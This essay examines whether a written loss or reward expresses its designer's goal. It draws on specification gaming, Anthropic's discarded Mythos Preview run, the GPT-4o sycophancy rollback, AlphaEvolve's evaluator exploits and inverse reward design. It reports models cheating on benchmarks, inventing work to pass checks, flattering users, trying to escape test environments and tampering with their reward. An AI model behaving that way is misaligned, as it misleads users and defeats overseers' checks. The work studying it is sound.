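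Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two categories fuzzy, and they sort some cases by how the researchers fixed them. If the StarCraft researchers had penalised agents for letting the built-in program take over, the survey would have counted this as exploiting a flawed reward. The hide-and-seek researchers changed both the reward and the environment to fix their problem. A designer's goal is therefore expressed partly by the reward and partly by the environment, and sometimes it also includes rules that nobody thought to write.

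### How often do current models do it?

Language models now often work as agents that can run programs and read files, which gives them more ways to game a task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings. In one, a model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The model knows that a program will check only that it submitted a correctly formatted answer for every task. It counts as gaming if the model invents a summary and passes the check without mentioning the missing article. In another, a model writes code that must pass a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong answer. Passing every test counts as gaming.

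All the leading models tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models to study the effect of reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In every pair, the model with more of this training gamed between 32% and 170% more often. These increases are relative, so a model that gamed 10% of tasks before the training would game between 13.2% and 27% after it.

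The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learn to game tasks like those they trained on, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the untrained models sometimes weren't capable enough to game the harder tasks. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater ability.

When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Some of the gaming may therefore have come from uncertainty about what to do with an impossible task. Telling models not to use a particular exploit also reduced gaming in most models, but didn't eliminate it.

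*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to remove this kind of uncertainty. Its tasks appear possible, and the instructions make clear that the user expects honest work. For example, an agent in a tournament has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened it in its next action.

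Across ten categories of task, the overall cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied widely between tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research and in none at creative writing.

The wording of the task also affected how much agents cheated. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. An agent told to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think it was allowed to use a chess program, so the earlier wording left unclear what the user wanted.

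In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer to a word puzzle. Software recorded whether a model used them. On average, the 12 models tested used at least one loophole in 17.2% of runs, each consisting of three games. In separate experiments with five models, gaming generally became more common as the games got harder, and forbidding it reduced but did not eliminate it.

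### What the tests show about training

These tests are only indirect evidence about the written loss. They don't train the models, and the scores the models exploit are not the rewards developers used in training. A model might exploit a faulty test because training rewarded similar exploits, or because training taught it a general style of reasoning that leads to such exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much each contributes because they lack access to the training environments of the leading models.

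The tests also don't involve a disappointed designer. The CheatBench researchers didn't need to know where the photograph came from, and they planted the loophole to see whether agents would use it. CheatBench even counts unsuccessful attempts to cheat, which may not earn a high score by any measure. Its results show that models often do what a user would object to, but not that an objective failed to express its writers' goal.

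Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it had gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic restarted from an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

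In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The model didn't behave as badly before this training.

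This experiment links behaviour during use to rewards during training, which the tests alone can't do. But Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

### The update OpenAI took back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached all users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and for this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of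 answers.

OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the new signal from those of the other changes.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call". In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

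OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the reward did not match that written standard. A company may also withdraw a product to protect its reputation, but that would still mean it wanted something other than high ratings.

### Does the word "gaming" assume the answer?

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game famous for its 37th move, which broke the conventions that players learn. The move was as unexpected as flipping a brick, but David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, called it brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues place the move and the brick flip on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and admit that they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

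They don't draw a sceptical conclusion from this, but a critic could. We call the flipped brick gaming because we assume the designers wanted stacked bricks. If the label depends on that assumption, it isn't evidence that their goal differed from the reward.

Models sometimes raise the same question in their own reasoning. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found a ready-made solution that the researchers had planted, considered whether using it would be an exploit, and decided that it was valid problem-solving. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts an exploit only if the agent's commands themselves show its purpose, as when they edit the program that collects the results. It records ambiguous specification gaming separately. This makes the count more reliable and establishes what the agent was doing, but it doesn't establish what the designer wanted.

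The critic's objection fails if we can collect evidence of the designer's goal without first deciding whether the behaviour was gaming. Some of this evidence predates the behaviour. Popov and colleagues had labelled their 0.25 reward as a reward for grasping, and OpenAI had put CoastRunners in a benchmark for racing. These records are also evidence against the suggestion that the designers wanted a high score at first and changed their minds when they saw the result.

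How designers respond to specification gaming is also evidence of their goals. Anthropic gave up three days of training, and the Pokémon researcher changed the reward so that flowers no longer earned it. A person who wanted as many "new" screens as possible would have had no reason to change the reward.

The clearest evidence comes from cases where designers were pleased with a score until they learned how the agent had earned it. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to find the Oracle, a character in the dungeon game NetHack. Its measured success rate was 40%, far higher than the researchers expected. Then they found that the agent was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change their appearance at random. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success recorded a success. This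 discovery didn't change the success rate, so it wouldn't have mattered to the researchers if they had wanted only the number.

We can also use this kind of evidence to tell when a behavior has been mislabeled as an exploit. Dharna and colleagues' list of exploits includes a simulated humanoid that fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. But its designers wanted as many different ways of moving as possible. They had removed a rule that ended each trial when the robot fell, to see what would happen, and the survey mentions no attempt to prevent the sliding. Judged by what the designers did, this case is closer to AlphaGo's move than to the flipped brick.

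The evidence sometimes shows that a designer did want the score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use games to test learning algorithms may not care whether an agent uses a loophole, since a high score still shows that the algorithm works. These researchers would count the looping boat as a success.

### A good score and a dissatisfied designer

With a surrogate loss, a designer can be satisfied even when the written loss is high, as with the filter that sorts every message correctly by a tiny margin. This doesn't settle whether a low loss would always satisfy the designer, and the guarantees for calibrated surrogates even encourage the idea that it would.

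In specification gaming, the score is good and the designer is still dissatisfied. Overfitting can look similar, because a filter that has memorised old mail has a low training loss and disappoints its engineer. But its loss on new mail is high, so the engineer can still say that the loss measures what matters and that the filter hasn't really achieved a low one. The boat's designers can't say this, because in another race on the same course the boat would go back to the lagoon and get a high score again.

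Some behavior that people call gaming doesn't fit this description. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that learned to make a crafting table appear in its inventory without building it. The program counted this as success and gave the agent the reward for the item. But the table didn't work, so the agent couldn't use it to make the tools that would have earned further rewards. Its total reward was lower than it could have been, so even a designer who wanted only a high total would have been disappointed.

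Clark and Amodei used the boat's score because they thought it would reflect finishing the race, and they had no further use for it once it didn't. Their dislike of the looping boat doesn't show this by itself, because someone who cared about both points and racing might also dislike it on balance. But that person would count the extra 20% in the boat's favour, and OpenAI doesn't do so in its account.

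## Can a loss nobody values for its own sake still be the designer's goal?

The designers of the racing boat lost interest in its score once the score proved misleading. That doesn't mean the score was never their goal, because people drop most means that stop serving their purpose. Someone walking to the station to catch a train will turn back on hearing that no trains are running, but until then that person's goal was to reach the station.

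Philosophers distinguish a final goal, wanted for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, wanted only as a means to something else. The use of surrogate losses shows that a low loss is rarely a designer's final goal, but it can still be an instrumental one. There is a good case that people who intend an end also intend the means they have chosen.

### Pumping water and lowering a loss

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping poisoned water into a house's tank to kill the people who live there. If someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say he is working the pump. He is doing that to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household. Anscombe treats this as one action that the man performs intentionally under each of these descriptions. The pump also clicks in a noticeable rhythm, but he isn't pumping to make it click.

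The spam filter's engineer can answer a similar series of questions. She is running the program to lower the logistic loss, and lowering the loss to get fewer misfiled messages. The run also warms the room, but that isn't why she is running it. Anscombe writes that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and the engineer may spend weeks trying to get the loss down from 0.30 to 0.25.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives a more detailed test. A person who intends something looks for ways to bring it about, rejects plans that conflict with it, and adjusts what they are doing if it becomes less likely to happen. Bratman contrasts two wartime pilots. One plans to bomb a munitions factory and expects the bombs to kill the children in the school next to it. The other plans to bomb a school because he wants to break the enemy's will by killing the children.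 If the children leave beforehand, only the second pilot has to change his plan, because only he intended their deaths.

Lowering the loss passes this test. The engineer tries several learning rates to find one that makes the loss fall, avoids changes to the program that would stop it falling, and restarts the run if the loss suddenly jumps. Bratman also argues that it is irrational to intend an end without intending the means one believes necessary. Neither book discusses machine learning, but both imply that an engineer who has decided to reduce misfiled mail by minimising the logistic loss intends to minimise that loss.

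An engineer can intend to minimise a loss without valuing a low loss for its own sake. KataGo, a strong open-source program that plays Go, has a neural network that learns to choose moves and estimate the chance of winning. It also learns to predict other things, such as which player owns each point on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that KataGo does not use these extra predictions when it plays. The losses for these predictions serve only to speed up training.

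Suppose someone gave KataGo's developer a separate program that already made these predictions perfectly. Its loss on them would be zero, but the developer would gain nothing because the network that chooses the moves would not have learned anything. Similarly, someone who jogs to a lamp-post to get fit intends to reach it, but a lift there would not help. The spam filter is different because the engineer would gladly accept a ready-made filter with a very low loss on new mail.

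### When the means stops working

A designer who gives up on a low loss when it stops bringing about the end can still have had it as a goal, because we would expect someone with an instrumental goal to give up a means that no longer works. This answers an objection to Anscombe and Bratman based on specification gaming. The objection is that the designer wanted a low loss only so far as it brought about the end, so perhaps it was never the goal. Bratman describes intentions as stable but open to revision. People don't reconsider their plans at every moment, but they should when they learn that a plan will fail. The boat's designers could consistently intend a high score, then drop that intention when they saw the boat circling.

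The reply does establish the narrower point that the engineer's intention has a condition the program lacks. She intends, roughly, to lower the loss as long as this reduces misfiled mail, while the program contains only the instruction to lower it. A lower value is always better by the formula, even when it doesn't reduce misfiled mail, but the engineer wouldn't consider it better in that case. The loss is therefore her goal in the sense that she intends to lower it for a reason, but not in the sense that she wants whatever scores best.

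This partly defends the idea that a trained system borrows its goal from its designer, since the system could borrow an instrumental goal. But the idea still has a problem once the designers have seen the boat circling. They no longer want a high score, even as a means, but the boat goes on collecting points.

### Inferring wants from choices

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 that became known as revealed preference. If someone buys apples when pears cost the same, we can conclude that they prefer apples. On this view, a designer who wrote one formula when they could have written countless others wants what that formula rewards, whatever they say about it.

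But designers usually choose more than once. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) recounts how Sony researchers trained an agent to race against champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded progress along the track and penalized mistakes such as hitting a wall. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without risking a collision. The researchers then added a reward for overtaking.

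Under Samuelson's theory, someone who picks A when B is available shouldn't later pick B when A is still available. Sony's researchers could have used either reward both times, so their choices were inconsistent if they were choosing between formulas for their own sake. Their choices make sense if they were choosing between the results they expected. They wanted to win races both times, and between the two choices they learned that rewarding progress made the agent follow other cars.

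Mathewson's account of OpenAI's program for the video game Dota supports the same interpretation. Experts on the game wrote a reward that added up many signals, and the team adjusted it a handful of times. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, the agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while partway through. Choosing the longer formula therefore shows that the team preferred faster learning, but it is little evidence of whether anyone valued the extra signals for their own sake.

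Revealed preference is more useful if we apply it to everything designers do, including when they stop training, which runs they discard and which finished system they release. These decisions usually follow the task metric, and they sometimes go against the written loss. This is evidence that designers want something other than a low loss. It doesn't show whether they want a good task metric for its own sake, because people choose means as well as ends.

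### Defining a win

The distinction between the written objective and the goal may seem unimportant when the two match almost exactly, as in Go. Mathewson notes that AlphaGo's reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, which is hard to improve on if the designer wants a program that wins.

Someone still has to define a win. When a game ends, human Go players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A program needs a rule that gives a score without this agreement, so AlphaGo and its successors trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive.

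Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, and it exploited the difference between these ways of scoring. The program takes one corner and leaves hopeless stones inside the area KataGo controls. KataGo passes early, the other program passes too, and the game ends. Because the hopeless stones count as alive, KataGo gets no points for the territory around them and loses. The program trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that doesn't look ahead, but human amateurs beat the program.

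This was a success for Wang and colleagues, who were looking for weaknesses in KataGo, but it would have disappointed someone who had used the same reward to get a strong Go player. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early, a new program learned to surround and capture a large group of KataGo's stones. The program won 72% of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. These captures don't depend on how anyone counts dead stones, but a program can still beat KataGo without playing Go well.

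### Proofs that a computer accepts

A mathematician can ask a language model to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Developers train models to write such proofs by rewarding the ones Lean accepts. The reward seems to match the goal closely, since an accepted proof is normally correct.

However, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked whether such statements match the problems they are supposed to express. Natural numbers in Lean can't go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. In one problem, the translator wrote as an assumption that no number smaller than N is a period of a sequence. But zero is smaller than N, and every sequence repeats after zero steps,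 so the assumptions contradicted each other and a model could prove the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. Many versions contain the same problems, so these numbers aren't an error rate.

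The software can also have bugs. An older version of Lean sometimes reported success for a proof that hadn't gone through the usual check. At least three of the proofs published for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A July 2026 release note (Lean, 2026) described a bug in the kernel itself that a malicious program could use to get any statement accepted.

Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, had used it with help from AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes Lean's developers as saying it was "not a valid proof". They fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report. If acceptance by the kernel had been their final goal, they would have had no reason to change it.

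### Searching for mathematical objects

In some problems, the score is the quantity that mathematicians want to maximise. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) gives the example of fitting squares into a larger square without overlaps, where the goal is to maximise the sum of the smaller squares' side lengths. The paper describes trying 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator scores what the programs find.

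Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator. In one problem, the goal was a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. An early evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve placed many corners at almost the same point, and the evaluator counted their distances as equal. They then divided each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which multiplies the error by 10,000 if that side is 0.01. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

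In another problem, they wanted seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch each other. They could have scored each arrangement by the number of touching cylinders, but a continuous loss gave the search better guidance. They added up

(2 − d)²

over all pairs, where d is the distance between the two cylinders' central lines. Two cylinders touch exactly when d is 2, so the loss is zero only if every pair touches.

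AlphaEvolve got the loss for seven cylinders down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. With eight, it couldn't get below 0.003. The written loss matches the goal here only at zero. A mathematician looking for eight touching cylinders would have no use for an arrangement that lowered the loss from 0.003 to 0.002, except as a step towards zero. Even at 10⁻²³, the mathematician still has to prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

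The evaluator had a different weakness in a guessing game, where AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model, which had been given the function and told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found ways of asking whether the function was periodic that made the model repeat the whole formula in its answer. The best programs were then the ones that got the formula out of the model fastest. Georgiev and colleagues stopped this by allowing only the answers "yes" and "no".

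### Competing for the smallest file

Compression contests are harder to cheat. The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. Its score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it, so hiding the text inside the program doesn't help. A company that only needed to store this file cheaply could use the score almost unchanged.

The Hutter Prize's organisers want to encourage people to develop "universally" smart compressors, according to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Mahoney, who ranks compressors on the same text, says his benchmark is meant to encourage research in artificial intelligence and language processing, not to find the best compressor. Critics object that contestants will tailor their programs to this one file. In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the organisers defend the score as a means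 to their aim, replying that a program that learns rules from the text will do better than one with thousands of handwritten rules, and will also compress other texts well.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest in 2026 scored language models by a measure very close to their training loss. Contestants had ten minutes on eight processors to train a model that, together with its code, fitted into 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text. A model that gives the next token a probability of 1/8 needs three bits to encode it, so the score is next-token loss in different units. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report in *Parameter Golf* that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058.

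The contestant Maio got a lower score than that, 0.9642, with a cache that recorded short sequences of tokens. *Return to the Competition* describes how Maio learned the same day that the organisers had retroactively banned such caches. The organisers evidently didn't want every low score. OpenAI says in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that one of its goals was to find talented people, and a contestant with a banned entry could still help it do that.

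Maio had more reason than OpenAI to want a low number, but his disappointment at the ban suggests that the number was a means for him too. The ban changed only whether the 0.9642 would count in the contest, not the number itself.

### Coming to value the measure

People can also start to want a measure for its own sake. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had applied for American citizenship and then joined an American expedition to Antarctica. Officials applied the law strictly and ruled that the voyage had interrupted his required five years of continuous residence.

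Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied a related effect, which they called surrogation, among people acting as managers. A company that wants satisfied customers might measure satisfaction with a survey. A manager surrogates by treating the survey score as if it were customer satisfaction. *Lost in Translation* (2012) reported that people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

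Acting on a measure doesn't prove that someone values it. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation* distinguishes changes in behaviour from changes in what people care about, and retells a case from Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes*. A company's accounting system counted a useful by-product as inventory, which made a plant look worse at the end of the year. Managers threw the by-product away, and later had to buy the same material from competitors at three times the price. They may have known this was wasteful and done it to make the accounts look better.

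The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a person's values change. The person starts with rich and subtle values, encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate their reasoning and motivation, which makes their life worse. Nguyen compares this with games, whose goals are clearer than those of ordinary life. Unlike a player, who can drop a game's goal after an evening, a person whose values have been captured keeps the simplified goal.

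The same could happen to the spam filter's engineer. Suppose she spends a year lowering the logistic loss and then learns that the latest reduction made the filter misfile more mail. If she is still pleased with the lower loss, and would choose it over fewer misfiled messages, then lowering the loss has become one of her final goals. This can happen without any change to the code, so whether a written loss is its designer's final goal depends on facts about the designer that the formula doesn't show.

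The experiments on managers didn't measure how often this happens to engineers. In a second paper, from 2013, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy that the measure represented. This suggests that engineers who inherit a metric may be more at risk than those who decided what the system was for. But *The Inexact Sciences* argues that people who design a measure can also come to mistake it for what it represents.

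### The engineer and the company

So far, "the designer" has mostly meant one person, but the people who write a loss usually work for somebody else. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an AI system's goals come from people, and that any goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals of those people's goals. Popa's example is a program that monitors people's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. Overestimating makes sense if the overall goal is to get people to seek help, and the program's designers chose that goal.

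Popa also holds that responsibility can extend beyond the designers, for example to the doctors who judged the program suitable for a patient. The people involved may want different things from the program. An engineer may want accurate warnings, the company may want subscribers, and a doctor may want to miss as few emergencies as possible. If we trace the program's goal only to "people", we still don't know which of these aims the written loss serves.

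The code that Twitter published in 2023 for ranking posts in its feed estimated the chance that a user would respond to a post in various ways and added up the estimates, counting a reply 27 times as much as a like. The network that makes such estimates is trained to reduce its prediction errors. Low prediction error is a means to ranking posts by engagement, which is itself a means to something else, since Twitter's engineers wrote that they had adjusted the weights over time to improve the platform's metrics.

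In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first, and asked users about posts from both. The engagement-based feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown users fewer opposing views.

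An engineer who uses engagement to estimate whether people like what they see should count these results as a failure of the proxy. A company that sells advertising may not count them as a failure, because people who keep scrolling see more advertisements whether or not they enjoy the posts. The study measured users' reactions, not what Twitter's engineers or owners wanted, so it doesn't show whether anyone there considered the feed a failure.

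Engagement is closer to the company's goal than to this engineer's, but it is still a means for the company. Facebook reported in January 2018 that it had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that focusing on meaningful connections would make the business stronger in the long run. If he was right, the company gave up some engagement for later profit. An engineer whose bonus depended on that year's engagement would have had a reason to keep the videos.

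## Is the written loss a message about the designer's goal?

Someone who writes "milk" on a shopping list doesn't say it should be fresh, but whoever does the shopping won't buy sour milk. The word is evidence of what the writer wants, and the shopper combines it with other things they know. Perhaps we should read a written loss the same way.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to robots. It treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer had in mind, and describes how a robot could infer the intended reward from the written one.

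### Lava on a new map

In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind when she writes the reward. Later the robot comes to some lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the written reward, t the true reward and M the training environment. Then

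P(w | t, M) ∝ exp(β · V(w, t))

where V(w, t) is the amount of true reward the designer would expect from a robot that follows w in M. The number β measures how well the designer chooses. If β is 0, she picks a reward at random, and if it is large, she nearly always picks the best one available. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(t | w, M) ∝ P(t) · exp(β · V(w, t)) / Z(t)

Here P(t) is the probability of t before the robot considers the written reward, and Z(t) is the sum of exp(β · V) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(t) prevents a true reward from seeming likely just because it gives every route a high score. If t gave an extra 100 points for every possible route, exp(β · V) and Z(t) would rise by the same factor, so their ratio would stay the same.

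Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and the other over four cells of grass. Alice's reward is −1 for each cell of dirt and −2 for each cell of grass. The dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −8, so the robot takes the dirt route. The only other reward she could have chosen would have sent it over the grass. The table lists four things she might want. The robot starts by assigning them equal probability, and β is 1.

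| What Alice might want | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Chance she would write her reward | Probability given her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | −1 | −2 | 0 | 88% | 32% |
| Lava is terrible | −1 | −2 | −10 | 88% | 32% |
| Lava is wonderful | −1 | −2 | +10 | 88% | 32% |
| Grass is no worse than dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | 12% | 4% |

The 88% is e^(−6)/(e^(−6) + e^(−8)). It is the same whether lava is harmless, terrible or wonderful, because the training map has no lava, so the robot can learn nothing about lava from Alice's reward. It can learn something about grass, because if Alice didn't mind grass, she would probably have sent the robot over it. The probability that she doesn't mind grass therefore drops from 25% to 4%.

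Now the robot finds a short route over two cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over six cells of dirt. Under Alice's literal reward, the lava route scores −2 and the detour −6. Averaging over the four possibilities also favours the lava route, because the good and bad values for lava cancel out. To avoid the lava, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain. If it compares the worst score each route could have, the lava route gets −12 and the detour −6, so it takes the detour.

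Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold if the designer hadn't thought of gold. The robot's choices also depend on where the designer sets zero. If she redefines the features so that one of two options always scores zero, the robot will choose that option unless the other scores above zero under every reward it considers possible.

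### Do designers choose rewards that work in training?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps that were 5% lava, using rewards designed for maps without lava. In one version, which imitated the racing boat, two sensors always agreed in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other a target. In harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and had no label for lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written. All the methods struggled when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as a target.

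The researchers picked the written rewards at random or fixed them in advance, without involving real designers. The experiments therefore show that a robot can use the assumption to avoid harm, but not that people write rewards the way it describes.

The racing boat is a difficult case for the assumption, because the boat looped in the same game it trained on. A system that assumed its reward was a good choice for training would infer that its designers wanted it to loop. The formula can still account for the boat, since V depends on what the designer expects the robot to do, and Clark and Amodei expected the boat to finish the race. But then the system needs to know what they expected, which it can't learn from the game's score. Booth and colleagues cite their findings in support of inverse reward design, but those findings raise the same problem, because over half of the experts they studied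 wrote rewards that failed on the task they were given.

More evidence from the designer can help identify the intended goal. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment. Their method treats all of these rewards as observations of one true reward. Suppose Alice gets a second map, which includes the shortcut over lava, and writes a reward that sends the robot the long way round. By the same calculation, the probability that she considers lava terrible rises from 32% to 98%. Ratner and colleagues tried their method with people in a grid world and a motion-planning task.

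*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer knows "implicitly". A designer can know that she doesn't want her robot in lava without ever having thought about it.

Some recent work treats the designer's goal as uncertain without trying to reconstruct the designer's choice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses worst-case training, which requires an assumption about how closely Alice's reward correlates with what she wants, but not knowledge of which maps she had in mind. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use to study catastrophes, the agent doesn't know the true reward either, and simply maximises the written one. Calling a reward evidence of a goal changes what a system does only if someone builds the system to use it as evidence.

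### Literal meaning and unwritten terms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people understand each other. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true even if all the apples are red, but listeners usually conclude that some of them aren't, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

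This reasoning depends on what else the speaker could easily have said. If Alice's training map had contained lava, she would have had a reason to penalise it, and the lack of a penalty would suggest that she didn't mind it. Because the map had no lava, the missing penalty is no evidence either way.

A sentence can also have a literal meaning that nobody intends. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) describe a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor. The girl piles her toys on the bed and can go on playing. Taken completely literally, the mother's words rule out the bed too, since it stands on the floor, but neither of them wants the bed gone. The words have this meaning because of how English works, whatever either of them intends.

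Similarly, mathematics determines which spam filter has the lowest average logarithm, whether or not anyone wants that filter. So a written loss can have a literal meaning that is nobody's goal. The comparison shows only that this is possible. People sometimes mean exactly what they say. For example, a mathematician who wants to maximise the total side length of some packed squares can write down exactly that.

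In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that rewards are incomplete for many of the same reasons as contracts. A contract may literally require a farmer to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, but the farmer doesn't mean to promise delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. People can't foresee every situation, and covering all the ones they can foresee would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

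People also leave things out of contracts deliberately. A school that wants high test scores may still pay its teachers a fixed salary, because teachers paid by test scores might neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Anyone who read the contract as a list of the school's goals would wrongly conclude that the school didn't care about scores. Similarly, someone who looked only at the training loss of Autor's unweighted pneumonia model would wrongly conclude that its engineer considered a missed case no worse than a false alarm.

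Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. One day a vase is in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over, but the worker walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would feel guilty about breaking it. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like this implied terms.

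Courts and customs supply many of a contract's implied terms, whatever the employer wants. Some protect the worker, who doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out. If a reward is like a contract, the complete agreement can include limits that its designer never wanted. Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the designer's problem either, because a broken vase wouldn't matter if the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

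### Who is listening?

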